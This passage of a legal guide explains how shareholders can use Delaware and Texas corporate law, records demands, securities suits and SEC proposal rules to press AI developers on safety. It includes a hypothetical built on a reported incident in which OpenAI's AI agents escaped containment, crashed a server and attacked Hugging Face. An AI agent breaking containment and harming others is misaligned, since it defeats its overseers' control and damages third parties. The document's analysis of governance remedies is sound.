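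These claims almost always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Three people died after Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria. Its board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Board minutes showed no discussion of warnings that managers had received. The company argued that its managers followed food safety regulations and discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed anyway, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors appeared to have made no effort to monitor it.

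The Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing in 2021. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders had used Section 220 to obtain more than 630,000 pages of records before they sued. According to their complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it. The directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem and did not investigate the aircraft's safety themselves.

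Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed both kinds of oversight claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. They settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and create an office to hear employees' concerns. Safety campaigners may care more about these changes than about the money.

Unlike AI developers, food and aircraft makers such as Blue Bell and Boeing operate under detailed safety regulations. This matters because Delaware courts are much more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring legal duties than for misjudging business risks. In 2022, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity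 for about two years. But two of its committees were responsible for the subject, and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith.

A lawsuit over an accident in an AI laboratory could resemble the SolarWinds case more than the Boeing case. Laws such as California's SB 53 bring such a lawsuit closer to the Boeing case by turning some of a developer's safety promises into legal obligations. A shareholder who can identify a broken legal duty will have a better case than one who can show only that the company ran a dangerous test.

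### Harm to everyone else

An oversight claim also has to concern harm to the company itself. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to change this. He argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta could leave its own shareholders worse off if it made money in ways that damaged the wider economy. He cited reports that Meta's research had linked Instagram to mental health problems among teenagers, and that the company had resisted changes that might reduce the time people spent on its services.

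In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the company they direct, not as owners of other investments. McRitchie also claimed that the directors had failed in their oversight because Meta had no system for monitoring the damage to its shareholders' other holdings. That claim failed for the same reason, since the directors had no duty to monitor such damage.

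Suppose an ordinary corporation releases a model that adds $5 billion to its own value but helps criminals cause $20 billion of losses at other companies. A pension fund that owns shares in all these companies may lose money overall. Under *McRitchie*, the fund cannot sue the developer's directors for those outside losses, even if the directors expected them. It would need to show that the release also threatened the developer, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers, or that the directors knowingly broke the law.

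Laster insisted that directors who fall under that last exception are disloyal even if the expected fines are smaller than the gains. Beyond this, he considered state corporate law "a poor vehicle" for dealing with harm to outsiders, because a company that disliked strict Delaware rules could incorporate elsewhere. He thought regulation should mainly deal with such harm. He also noted that founders can write different duties into a charter or form a PBC.

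### Asking the board first

An oversight claim is derivative, so the rule about asking the board first applies. Most shareholders try to show that asking would be pointless, because a shareholder who asks effectively accepts that the board is fit to decide, and courts usually respect a board's refusal to sue.

The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test in another case involving Meta's chief executive, *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021). The judge considers each director in turn and asks whether that person:

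- received a significant personal benefit from the alleged misconduct
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability on the claim
- lacks independence from someone in either position

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the directors (five on a board of nine), the shareholder can sue without asking the board. The judge looks at the board in office when the suit begins, so a company that has replaced several directors since an accident is harder to sue.

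Senate Bill 21 may have made the third question harder to answer for listed companies. It creates a presumption that a director who meets the stock exchange's independence standards has no disqualifying interest, which a shareholder can rebut only with "substantial and particularized facts." Micheletti and colleagues report that Vice Chancellor Lori Will, in *Ayers v. Foley* (June 2026), applied this presumption beyond the conflicted transactions that the bill mainly addresses. The presumption could help Anthropic's outside directors, but OpenAI Group's directors will not benefit until the company lists its shares.

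Oversight plaintiffs have to allege bad faith because most charters shield directors from damages for carelessness. Delaware began allowing this protection in 1986 so that the fear of being ruined by one honest mistake would not deter people from becoming directors. The protection does not cover disloyalty, and *Stone* classified a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyal, since a director who knowingly neglects the job is no longer trying to serve the company. Such a director can owe damages even without having gained personally.

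### A containment failure

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face can illustrate how the steps fit together. Before the attack, staff had noticed suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June 2026. The company had also resumed the tests after the agents crashed a server on 4 July. Suppose an employee who has owned shares in OpenAI Group since 2025 wants to know whether the directors failed in their duties.

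The employee's stated purpose would be to investigate whether the directors ignored a central risk. The employee could cite this sequence of events and California's lawsuit as a credible basis for the investigation. OpenAI might reply that these events show mistakes by staff, not directors. There is some precedent for overcoming that objection. Fox Rothschild describes a case in which the Court of Chancery ordered the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen to produce board-level documents about investigations into its opioid sales.

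| Record | Can the employee get it? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the Group's board and its committees | Yes | Whether directors discussed containment, and how often |
| Papers for a board vote on testing or on the Preparedness Framework | Yes, if directors received them in connection with that vote | The warnings directors had seen when they approved the policy |
| A briefing on the server crash that led to no action | Doubtful | Whether directors knew of a red flag |
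| Staff incident reports from 27 June and 4 July | Only if they went to the board for action, or the employee proves a compelling need | What managers knew, and whether they passed it on |
| The Safety Advisory Group's findings | On the same terms as the incident reports | Whether the company followed its own safety policy |
| The contract giving the Foundation's safety committee its approval right | Probably, if it counts as a shareholder contract of the kind Section 220 lists | Which events managers had to report to the committee |
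| Minutes of the Safety and Security Committee | Probably not | What the committee knew before the attack |

The most important gap in investors' access to OpenAI's records is the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee, its main check on dangerous releases. Section 220 covers committee records at the company in which a person holds shares, and can extend to companies it controls. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, which controls the Group and has no shareholders of its own. The committee's records are therefore largely out of investors' reach, although investors could ask for anything it sent to the Group's board in connection with a vote.

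The employee should first ask for the board's minutes and then, if necessary, for the two incident reports by date. A request for every email about safety would almost certainly fail, but a narrow one has a better chance, especially if the minutes do not show whether the directors heard about the server crash.

If the minutes showed that the board had never discussed how to contain the company's AI agents, the employee could compare the directors to Blue Bell's and argue that they had no reporting system. OpenAI would point to the Foundation's committee as its system, much as SolarWinds' directors relied on theirs. The outcome might then depend on whether anyone was required to tell the committee or the Group's board about an agent's escape.

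The employee would have a stronger claim if the records showed that directors knew about the crash and let the tests resume without asking whether the agents were contained. Even then, the directors could defend themselves by showing they relied in good faith on staff who said the problem was solved. They would find it much harder to explain evidence that they knew the tests would violate SB 53 or OpenAI's published policy under that law.

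If managers had kept the crash from the board, the case against most directors would be weaker, and the employee might then sue the executives. Laster notes in *McRitchie* that Delaware officers have oversight duties comparable to those of directors, though their duties apply differently in practice. The claim would still belong to the company, so the employee would have to show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue the executives.

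Finally, the employee would need to identify a loss to OpenAI Group, such as legal costs or lost customers. Hugging Face's losses would count only to the extent that OpenAI had to pay for them.

### Suing over safety statements

Investors can also sue a company under federal securities law for misleading them about safety. This is a direct claim, so they do not have to ask the board first. They generally have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If the false statement was in the registration statement for a public offering, investors who can trace their shares to that offering can sue the company without proving intent. An arbitration clause may keep either type of claim out of court.

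The SolarWinds litigation shows why suing over misleading public statements can be easier than bringing an oversight claim. Investors alleged that the company had exaggerated the quality of its cybersecurity before the attack. A federal judge in Texas allowed most of their case to proceed, and SolarWinds settled for $26 million, although the oversight claim over the same attack failed. The investors could compare specific public statements with the company's actual practices, and they did not need to prove that a majority of directors had knowingly neglected their duties.

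AI developers publish many such statements, including safety policies, test results and accounts of accidents. A promise to test every major model before release is easier to challenge than a general claim to take safety seriously, which courts often dismiss as too vague for investors to rely on. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer specific ones.

Many of the securities suits that investors filed over AI in 2025 concerned disappointing products rather than dangerous ones. In June 2025, for example, Apple shareholders filed a proposed class action alleging that the company misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI to its Siri assistant. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic's began trading only in November 2026, so stock market investors have had little chance to sue over either company's safety statements.

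## Putting a safety proposal to a shareholder vote

A shareholder of a listed company can also ask the other shareholders to vote on an AI safety question, without going to court or showing that anyone did wrong. The usual route is Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before the annual meeting. The rule covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and now Anthropic, but not OpenAI Group, which has no listed shares. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule, so it is worth checking that it is still in force before planning a proposal.

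### Qualifying and filing

A shareholder needs to have held one of these amounts of voting stock without a break:

- $2,000 for at least three years
- $15,000 for at least two years
- $25,000 for at least one year

Shareholders cannot pool their stock to reach these amounts, though they can pool it to sue over a PBC's balancing requirement. The filer must also promise to keep the shares until the meeting and offer times to discuss the proposal with the company. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting, and the proposal and the argument for it are limited to 500 words in total.

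The proposal must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) went out around 24 April, so a proposal for a 2027 meeting at the usual time would be due by 25 December 2026. If the paperwork has a fixable fault, such as a missing letter from a broker, the company has 14 days to point it out, and the shareholder then has 14 days to correct it.

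### Grounds for exclusion

A company must print a proposal that meets these conditions unless it can show that one of 13 grounds for exclusion applies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). For example, a company may leave out a proposal that contains false statements or asks for something the company has already done.

The "ordinary business" ground is the main obstacle for AI proposals. It lets a company exclude proposals about day-to-day management, which can include decisions about products. A proposal that raises a significant policy issue may be allowed, but SEC staff guidance from February 2025 requires the issue to be significant to that particular company. Even then, the company can exclude the proposal if it would micromanage the company.

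A proposal that Google delay its next model by six months would probably fail this test. A request for a report on how Alphabet's board oversees decisions to release models would have a better chance. The rule therefore gives filers a reason to ask for information about safety decisions, even when they would rather change them.

### Advisory votes and Delaware law

Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they pass. Delaware law gives the board the power to manage the company, and a binding instruction to shelve a model would intrude on that power. Shareholders can adopt binding bylaws, but in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008) the Delaware Supreme Court held that a bylaw may not force directors to act against their fiduciary duties. A bylaw requiring the board to hear from safety staff before a major release would have a reasonable chance of being valid, because it would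 regulate how directors decide and leave the decision to them.

SEC Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a proposal that is not a proper subject for shareholders under state law. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that even advisory proposals might fail this test at companies incorporated in Delaware. He argued that Delaware law gives shareholders no basic right to vote on advisory proposals, so a company could exclude them all unless its own rules create that right.

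Companies have printed advisory proposals for decades, and no Delaware court had adopted Atkins's argument when he made it. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8* (2025), the SEC's staff offered to consider requests based on state law during the 2025–26 season. They received none. Companies may have seen little to gain from testing a new legal theory against their own investors when they had easier ways to exclude a proposal.

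### The SEC steps back

Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement action. Both sides generally accepted the answer as final. The staff then stopped judging these requests for the 2025–26 season, except those based on state law. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, the staff would reply that they did not object.

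An executive order in December 2025 directed the SEC to review its rules on shareholder proposals and consider rescinding them, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In January 2026, the Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) asked the agency to reverse its new approach by the end of the season. Instead, on 14 August 2026, the staff stopped replying to any notices from companies excluding a proposal. Companies must still file these notices under the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026).

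The change had less effect on the 2026 season than critics had feared. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) found no sign that companies had become unusually aggressive. Shareholders submitted 627 proposals, 19% fewer than in 2025, and 398 went to a vote, a slightly larger share than the year before. But proposals on social issues fell by about a third, and the law firm suggests that filers may have avoided subjects that companies could easily exclude, an effect that can't be measured by counting only submitted proposals.

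A shareholder who disagrees with an exclusion now has to sue in federal court. Shareholders brought six such cases in the 2026 season, after roughly fifty years with almost none. Three settled, the companies essentially won two, and the shareholder won one. In one settled case, New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a request for workforce diversity data as ordinary business, and AT&T agreed to print the proposal shortly afterward. Unlike a large pension fund, a person with $2,000 of stock usually cannot afford to threaten a lawsuit like this.

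### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8 and leave the matter to state law and each company's own rules. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues mainly that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency, and also that it has held back the development of state law. A&O Shearman calls the first argument "startling" because it implies that the rule has been unlawful for much or all of its roughly 85 years.

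Without the rule, a shareholder could still present a proposal at the meeting, but would generally have to prepare and distribute separate proxy materials to win votes, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. A second change would make such campaigns harder to win. A company now cannot use the general voting authority on its proxy cards against a proposal left out of its proxy materials if the filer has contacted enough shareholders to pass it. Under the new plan, the company could do so for every shareholder who did not tick a box to refuse. If shareholders returned cards covering 100 million votes, and those who ticked the box held 20 million, management could cast the other 80 million against the proposal, even if many of those shareholders had never considered it.

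The SEC also plans to abolish notices of exempt solicitation, which investors file to make their case publicly to other shareholders, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026). The law firm expects the SEC to adopt the changes because all the current commissioners are Republican appointees, and says lawsuits may follow.

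James McRitchie, who now campaigns to keep the rule, warned in *Lobby Day* (2026) that a final vote on repeal could come before the 2027 season, but A&O Shearman thinks repeal is unlikely to affect that season. Since it is unclear how the SEC would treat proposals already submitted, someone with a proposal ready should meet the current deadline and keep proof of delivery.

A company can also voluntarily preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals. Microsoft has agreed to do so through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Other companies' investors could ask for the same commitment. A commitment in the charter would last longer than one in a policy or bylaw.

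### AI proposals in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet's shareholders voted on four proposals about AI in June 2026, and all failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, lists who filed the proposals and how the board replied. At Microsoft, the main AI proposal concerned misuse by customers, including armed forces.

| Meeting | Request | Lead filer | Board's answer | Support |
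|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | Inspire Investing | Sustainability reports already cover it | 1.50% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee's charter cover AI oversight | SHARE, for a United Church of Canada pension plan | The board has technical expertise and a new risk committee | 3.73% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | The company's AI Principles already reduce the risk | 9.26% |
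| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | Existing frameworks provide oversight | 12.21% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Report on whether its checks stop customers from using AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, with 55 other shareholders | Opposed | Vote due on 8 December |

The shareholder proposal at Microsoft won over 26% of the vote in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The filers' combined holdings have since grown from $80 million to more than $300 million. A separate 2025 proposal for a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records won over 27%. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that the board opposes all four shareholder proposals on the 2026 ballot, one of which concerns the company's data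 operations in conflict zones.

Shareholders rejected every investor proposal at Alphabet's 2025 meeting, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*. A proposal for an independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights won 14.29% of the vote, according to the investor network PRI. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, also submitted its proposal on training data at Meta and Amazon that year. Both boards opposed it, and shareholders at both companies rejected it.

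None of these proposals asked a company to delay releasing a model, or even to report on how it decides when one is safe to release. The requests about board oversight and customer misuse came closest. These votes therefore give little direct evidence of how investors would respond to a proposal about dangerous AI capabilities.

### Support among outside shareholders

The headline results at Alphabet understate what outside investors think, because insiders hold nearly all of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52.7% of the total vote between them. Alphabet does not publish results by class, but anyone can estimate outside support by assuming that every Class B share voted against a proposal. The calculation for the request about training data runs as follows:

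1. The 835,779,041 Class B shares, at ten votes each, carried about 8.358 billion votes.
2. Shareholders cast about 12.370 billion votes on the proposal, including abstentions. Removing the Class B votes leaves about 4.013 billion.
3. The proposal received about 1.511 billion votes in favour, which is 12.2% of the full total but about 38% of the remainder.

This method gives the highest possible figure for support outside Class B, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls it conservative. If some Class B holders did not vote, or voted in favour, support in the rest of the vote was below 38%.

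By the same method, support outside Class B was at most about 29% for the misinformation report, 11% for the oversight proposal and 5% for the water report, so the founders did not outvote a majority of outside investors on any of these questions. They probably did on a proposal to give every share one vote, which won 31.1% overall but as much as 96% outside Class B.

Meta also has Class B shares with ten votes each, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61% of the vote. If he opposes a proposal and everyone votes, it cannot win more than about 39%. A result of 15% would then mean that about 38% of the other votes supported it.

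These founder votes also affect whether a proposal can be resubmitted. A company may exclude a repeat proposal if the latest vote was within three years and received less than 5% support. The threshold is 15% after two votes in five years, and 25% after three or more. The request about training data received 12.31% at Alphabet in 2025 and 12.21% in 2026, so Alphabet could exclude it in 2027 even though outside shareholders supported it at a higher rate.

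### What a losing vote can change

Companies sometimes act on a proposal that has lost or that never reaches a vote. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders rejected two proposals about its facial recognition software. A proposal to stop selling it to governments won about 2% of the vote, and a request for a study of its risks won about 27%. Amazon suspended police use of the software in June 2020, amid nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd and just after IBM had announced it was leaving the business. The votes had brought the issue to the attention of Amazon's board, but they probably were not the reason for the suspension.

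A filer can also withdraw a proposal in return for a commitment. In 2021 the shareholder group As You Sow withdrew a proposal at Microsoft after the company agreed to commission a study on making its devices easier to repair. A commitment like this is easier to trace to the proposal because the company made it in exchange for the withdrawal. A company may prefer a modest study to a public vote, especially if it expects the proposal to win 30% or more of the vote.

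In June 2026, six months after the 26% vote, Microsoft published a summary of its inquiry into the Israeli military's use of its cloud. The inquiry, which Microsoft began after press reports, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in that cloud. The filers complain that the summary left out the methods and took no responsibility for harm. The vote may have added pressure to publish, but journalists deserve more of the credit for the discovery.

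Investors can also express dissatisfaction by voting against individual directors. John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's board and its governance committee, won 85% of the vote in 2026, or about 54% excluding Class B votes. A vote against a director does not record a reason, though, and many investors may have opposed him because of the unequal voting rights.

Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the AI oversight proposal. The proposal is a less likely cause of the committee than a shareholder derivative suit over antitrust violations, which Alphabet had already promised to settle in 2025 by creating such a committee. A derivative suit can therefore win a structural change that a shareholder vote has failed to secure.

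Shareholder proposals on children's safety at Meta had even less visible effect. The filers identified a serious financial risk years before Meta's August 2026 settlement, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore them.

### Cost and expertise

The SEC estimates that ending the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. Companies spend that money on lawyers, board time and discussions with filers. The SEC also argues that most proposals fail and that the rule gives small shareholders too much bargaining power over matters other investors may not care about. Alphabet's 2026 ballot gives this argument some support, since two proposals from conservative groups, about viewpoint diversity and content moderation, each won less than 1% even when the Class B votes are excluded.

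Most shareholders would struggle to judge whether an AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and they rarely see a company's unpublished test results. A company could therefore reasonably object to letting them choose a release date. That objection is much weaker when shareholders request information, which they need because the company knows more than they do.

McRitchie replies that a proposal takes about a page in a document the company already sends out, and can warn of a risk before it becomes a loss. He also points out that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. For a company like Alphabet, which earned $132 billion in 2025, even ten proposals at $49,000 each would be a trivial expense.

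McRitchie's evidence that governance proposals bring large financial benefits is less relevant to AI. He cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in a company's share price beyond what investors would otherwise expect. That research covers winning proposals about shareholders' rights, while nearly all AI proposals lose and many ask only for a report. He has a stronger case with proxy access, the right of shareholders to put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. Proxy access spread from six companies to about 800, which suggests that persistent proposals can change what companies regard as normal.

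Ending the rule might also move disputes into more expensive channels. *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (Corso, 2026) reports that some commenters told the SEC the plan could lead to more shareholder lawsuits. Companies would then save on printing and negotiation but might spend more in court.

### Texas's higher bar

Texas already lets some companies require filers to own much more stock than Rule 14a-8 does. Under Senate Bill 1057, in force since September 2025, a listed Texas corporation may require each filer to hold either $1 million of its voting stock or 3% of its voting shares. The filer must have held the stock for six months and must keep it through the meeting. The option is open to corporations that have their main office in Texas or list on a stock exchange based there.

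The filer must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power, which means sending campaign materials to many more shareholders than a few sympathetic funds. A church pension plan with $1 million of stock might be unable to pay for that. The threshold does not apply to director nominations.

While Rule 14a-8 remains in force, a shareholder who meets the federal conditions could argue that a company cannot use the Texas threshold to keep a proposal out of its proxy statement. Repealing the rule would remove that argument. This matters for AI because SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation. Its shareholders should check whether the bylaws include this threshold and how they restrict lawsuits.

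### Options for Anthropic's new shareholders

Rule 14a-8 requires shareholders to hold their shares for at least a year before filing a proposal, so investors who first bought Anthropic shares at its listing in November 2026 cannot use it until November 2027. At the offer price of $83, an investor would need 302 shares to qualify after one year, 181 after two or 25 after three. An employee or early investor might qualify sooner by counting voting shares held before the listing, although Anthropic could dispute what those shares were worth before they had a market price. The technology companies that hold only Class N shares cannot file, because a filer's shares must carry a vote on the proposal.

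New shareholders can vote their Class A shares immediately, and they can write to the board or to other investors. They may also be able to present a proposal at the annual meeting using their own campaign materials, if they meet the notice requirements in Anthropic's bylaws. If the SEC repeals the rule, Anthropic will have to print proposals only if Delaware law, its charter or its bylaws require it. Investors could therefore ask Anthropic now for a commitment like Microsoft's.

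The founders control 50.1% of the vote on shareholder proposals generally, enough to defeat any of these proposals, according to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If they also voted their Class A shares against a proposal and half of the remaining votes favoured it, total support would be only about 19%. A filer should publish the percentage of support among non-founder votes alongside the total, so that the board and other investors can see how much of the opposition came from the founders.

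## Checking for clauses that bar or burden shareholder suits

A company's charter or bylaws can make it harder for shareholders to sue, so anyone planning a suit should read both first. Some clauses only move a case to a particular court. Others stop small investors from suing together, or require a stake that almost no shareholder has. When SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, its bylaws contained all six main kinds of these clauses.

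### Where to look

A listed company's charter and bylaws are free to read on EDGAR, the SEC's online database, usually as Exhibits 3.1 and 3.2 to a filing. The prospectus also summarises them, often under the heading "Description of Capital Stock". A private company such as OpenAI Group files its charter with the state but not its bylaws, which a shareholder can request with a records demand.

The date of the bylaws also matters, because a company can add these clauses later. SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) let the board amend them without shareholder approval, while shareholders need a majority of all outstanding votes. Tesla (2025) added a minimum shareholding for derivative suits and a jury waiver on 15 May 2025, one day after the governor of Texas signed the law that allowed them.

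| Clause | What it blocks | Delaware | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Suing in any court the company has not chosen | Allowed, if at least one court in Delaware remains open to the claim | Allowed |
| Arbitration | Going to court at all | Barred for claims about internal affairs; lawyers disagree about securities claims | SpaceX uses it, but its clause is untested |
| Class-action waiver | Combining many small claims into one case | Unsettled, though federal law supports a waiver inside a valid arbitration clause | Unsettled, for the same reason |
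| Jury waiver | Asking a jury to decide the facts | Makes little difference to internal claims, since the Court of Chancery has no juries | Allowed |
| Fee-shifting | Suing without the risk of paying the company's legal costs | Banned | SpaceX applies it to claims that arbitrators find frivolous or improper |
| Ownership threshold | Derivative suits by smaller shareholders | None for ordinary derivative suits; the law sets one for PBC balancing claims | Allowed, up to 3% of the shares |

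### Delaware's rules

Fee-shifting clauses can deter a small investor from suing at all, because someone with $5,000 of stock might risk a $2 million legal bill. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a fee-shifting bylaw at ATP Tour, which runs men's professional tennis. The state's legislature responded the next year with Section 102(f), which banned such clauses for claims about a company's internal affairs. In 2025 the legislature extended the ban to other claims that people bring as shareholders.

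Forum clauses have a longer record in court. In *Cyan v. Beaver County* (2018), the US Supreme Court confirmed that state courts can hear claims over misleading share offerings and that defendants cannot move those cases to federal court. Companies could then face the same claims in both systems. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability and insurance, companies responded with charters that required shareholders to bring offering claims in federal court.

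In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld charter clauses that require shareholders to bring Securities Act claims in federal court. Morris Nichols' *Forum Selection Provisions* (2024) explains that the court relied on Section 102(b)(1), which lets a charter regulate the company's business and affairs. California courts have enforced these clauses too, starting with a case against the medical robot maker Restoration Robotics, according to Willkie (2021). Such a clause places only a fairly small burden on shareholders, since they can still bring a class action in federal court.

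Delaware law makes it harder to require arbitration. Section 115 forbids a charter or bylaw from barring internal claims, such as a claim that directors breached their duties, from the state's courts. Since August 2025 it has also covered shareholders' other claims. A company may restrict where shareholders bring those claims only if at least one court in Delaware with jurisdiction can hear them.

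Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* argues that Delaware's new rule effectively bars mandatory arbitration, because an arbitrator is not a court. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) argues the opposite, because the statute never mentions arbitration and a ban should be clear. The first reading fits the law's history better. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*, Delaware's lawmakers intended to stop companies from forcing shareholder claims into arbitration.

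### Texas Senate Bill 29

Texas has taken the opposite approach as it competes with Delaware for companies. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) lists what Senate Bill 29 offered companies in 2025. Besides the ownership threshold, forum clauses and jury waivers, the bill narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect records and gave directors stronger protection in court.

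Texas law presumes that a director acted in good faith, with enough information and within the law. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of the prospectus it filed before listing, a shareholder must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers. In a safety case, these rules would probably protect directors who approved a dangerous model without reading the test results, but they would not protect directors who knew the release would break the law.

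A Texas company can also ask a court to confirm early on that the directors reviewing a derivative claim are independent. Anyone who disputes their independence later needs new facts.

Delaware judges can also strike down a board's action as unfair under *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), even when the action complies with the statute and the bylaws. The Texas Lawbook describes Texas law as developing differently, so a Texas shareholder cannot count on a judge to strike down a harsh but lawful bylaw.

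### How xAI lost its public purpose

xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024, almost two years before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. A Nevada company drops that status by amending its articles of incorporation. This takes a shareholder vote but no approval from an outside body, unlike the changes for which OpenAI needs its Foundation's consent.

xAI no longer had a public purpose by the time of the merger, and the merger did not give it a new one. SpaceX's certificate of formation, the Texas equivalent of a charter, allows it to pursue any lawful business open to a for-profit corporation. A shareholder who objects to one of xAI's safety decisions therefore cannot invoke a balancing requirement and must rely on directors' ordinary duties under Texas rules. SpaceX's litigation clauses also cover its subsidiaries, so the shareholder cannot avoid them by suing the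 AI business instead of the parent.

### The price of a derivative suit

SpaceX set its ownership threshold for derivative suits at 3%, the most that Texas allows. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, that is $52.5 billion of stock. By comparison, Anthropic's shareholders need $2 million of stock to sue over how directors balanced the company's interests, and can bring other derivative claims with less.

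Estimates of the SpaceX threshold vary with the company's valuation. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, put it at roughly $37 billion in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), using an earlier valuation of $1.25 trillion. The offering valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer*. At that valuation, the threshold was about $53 billion, so a new investor would have had to buy about 71% of the stock on sale to reach it.

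Shareholders may be able to combine their holdings, since Tesla's bylaw, adopted under the same Texas law, counts a group's shares together. But even a group of large pension funds might struggle to reach 3% of SpaceX. According to Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, a coalition of pension officials wrote that probably only Elon Musk could meet the requirement. Deminor funds investors' lawsuits, so it has an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic supports their claim. Musk, who runs SpaceX, would be an obvious defendant in many such suits.

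### Following a fraud claim through the bylaws

Suppose SpaceX told investors that outside experts had tested every version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, before release, and managers knew this was false. The truth comes out and the share price falls. An investor who had bought 100 shares on the stock market loses $2,000 and wants to sue for fraud under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The claim would go through these stages:

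1. The bylaws send nearly all disputes between SpaceX and its shareholders to the Texas Business Court in Houston, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. They expressly include claims under federal securities law.
2. The Business Court cannot hear this claim, because Section 27 of the Exchange Act gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over it. If the investor sues in federal court, SpaceX can ask the judge to transfer the case to the Business Court, and the judge may refuse.
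3. Once a final judgment that nobody can appeal establishes that the claim does not belong in the Business Court, it goes to private arbitration in Houston under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce.
4. If a court finds the arbitration clause unenforceable, the claim goes to the federal court in Houston. If that court lacks jurisdiction, the state courts of Harris County are the last resort.

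An investor could choose the wrong court at the second stage. Consumer Finance Monitor describes an investor who files in the Business Court and waits for it to rule that it lacks jurisdiction. But SpaceX explained in its prospectus that such a ruling allows arbitration only if it comes from a court with jurisdiction over the dispute. The Business Court has no jurisdiction over Exchange Act claims, so an investor who started there might have to begin again in federal court. Investors must bring a federal fraud claim within two years of discovering the facts and within five years of the violation, so starting in the wrong court could leave them too little time.

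Starting in federal court may also be slow. A judge's refusal to transfer a case does not normally end the case, so it is unclear how soon an investor could get the final judgment the bylaws require.

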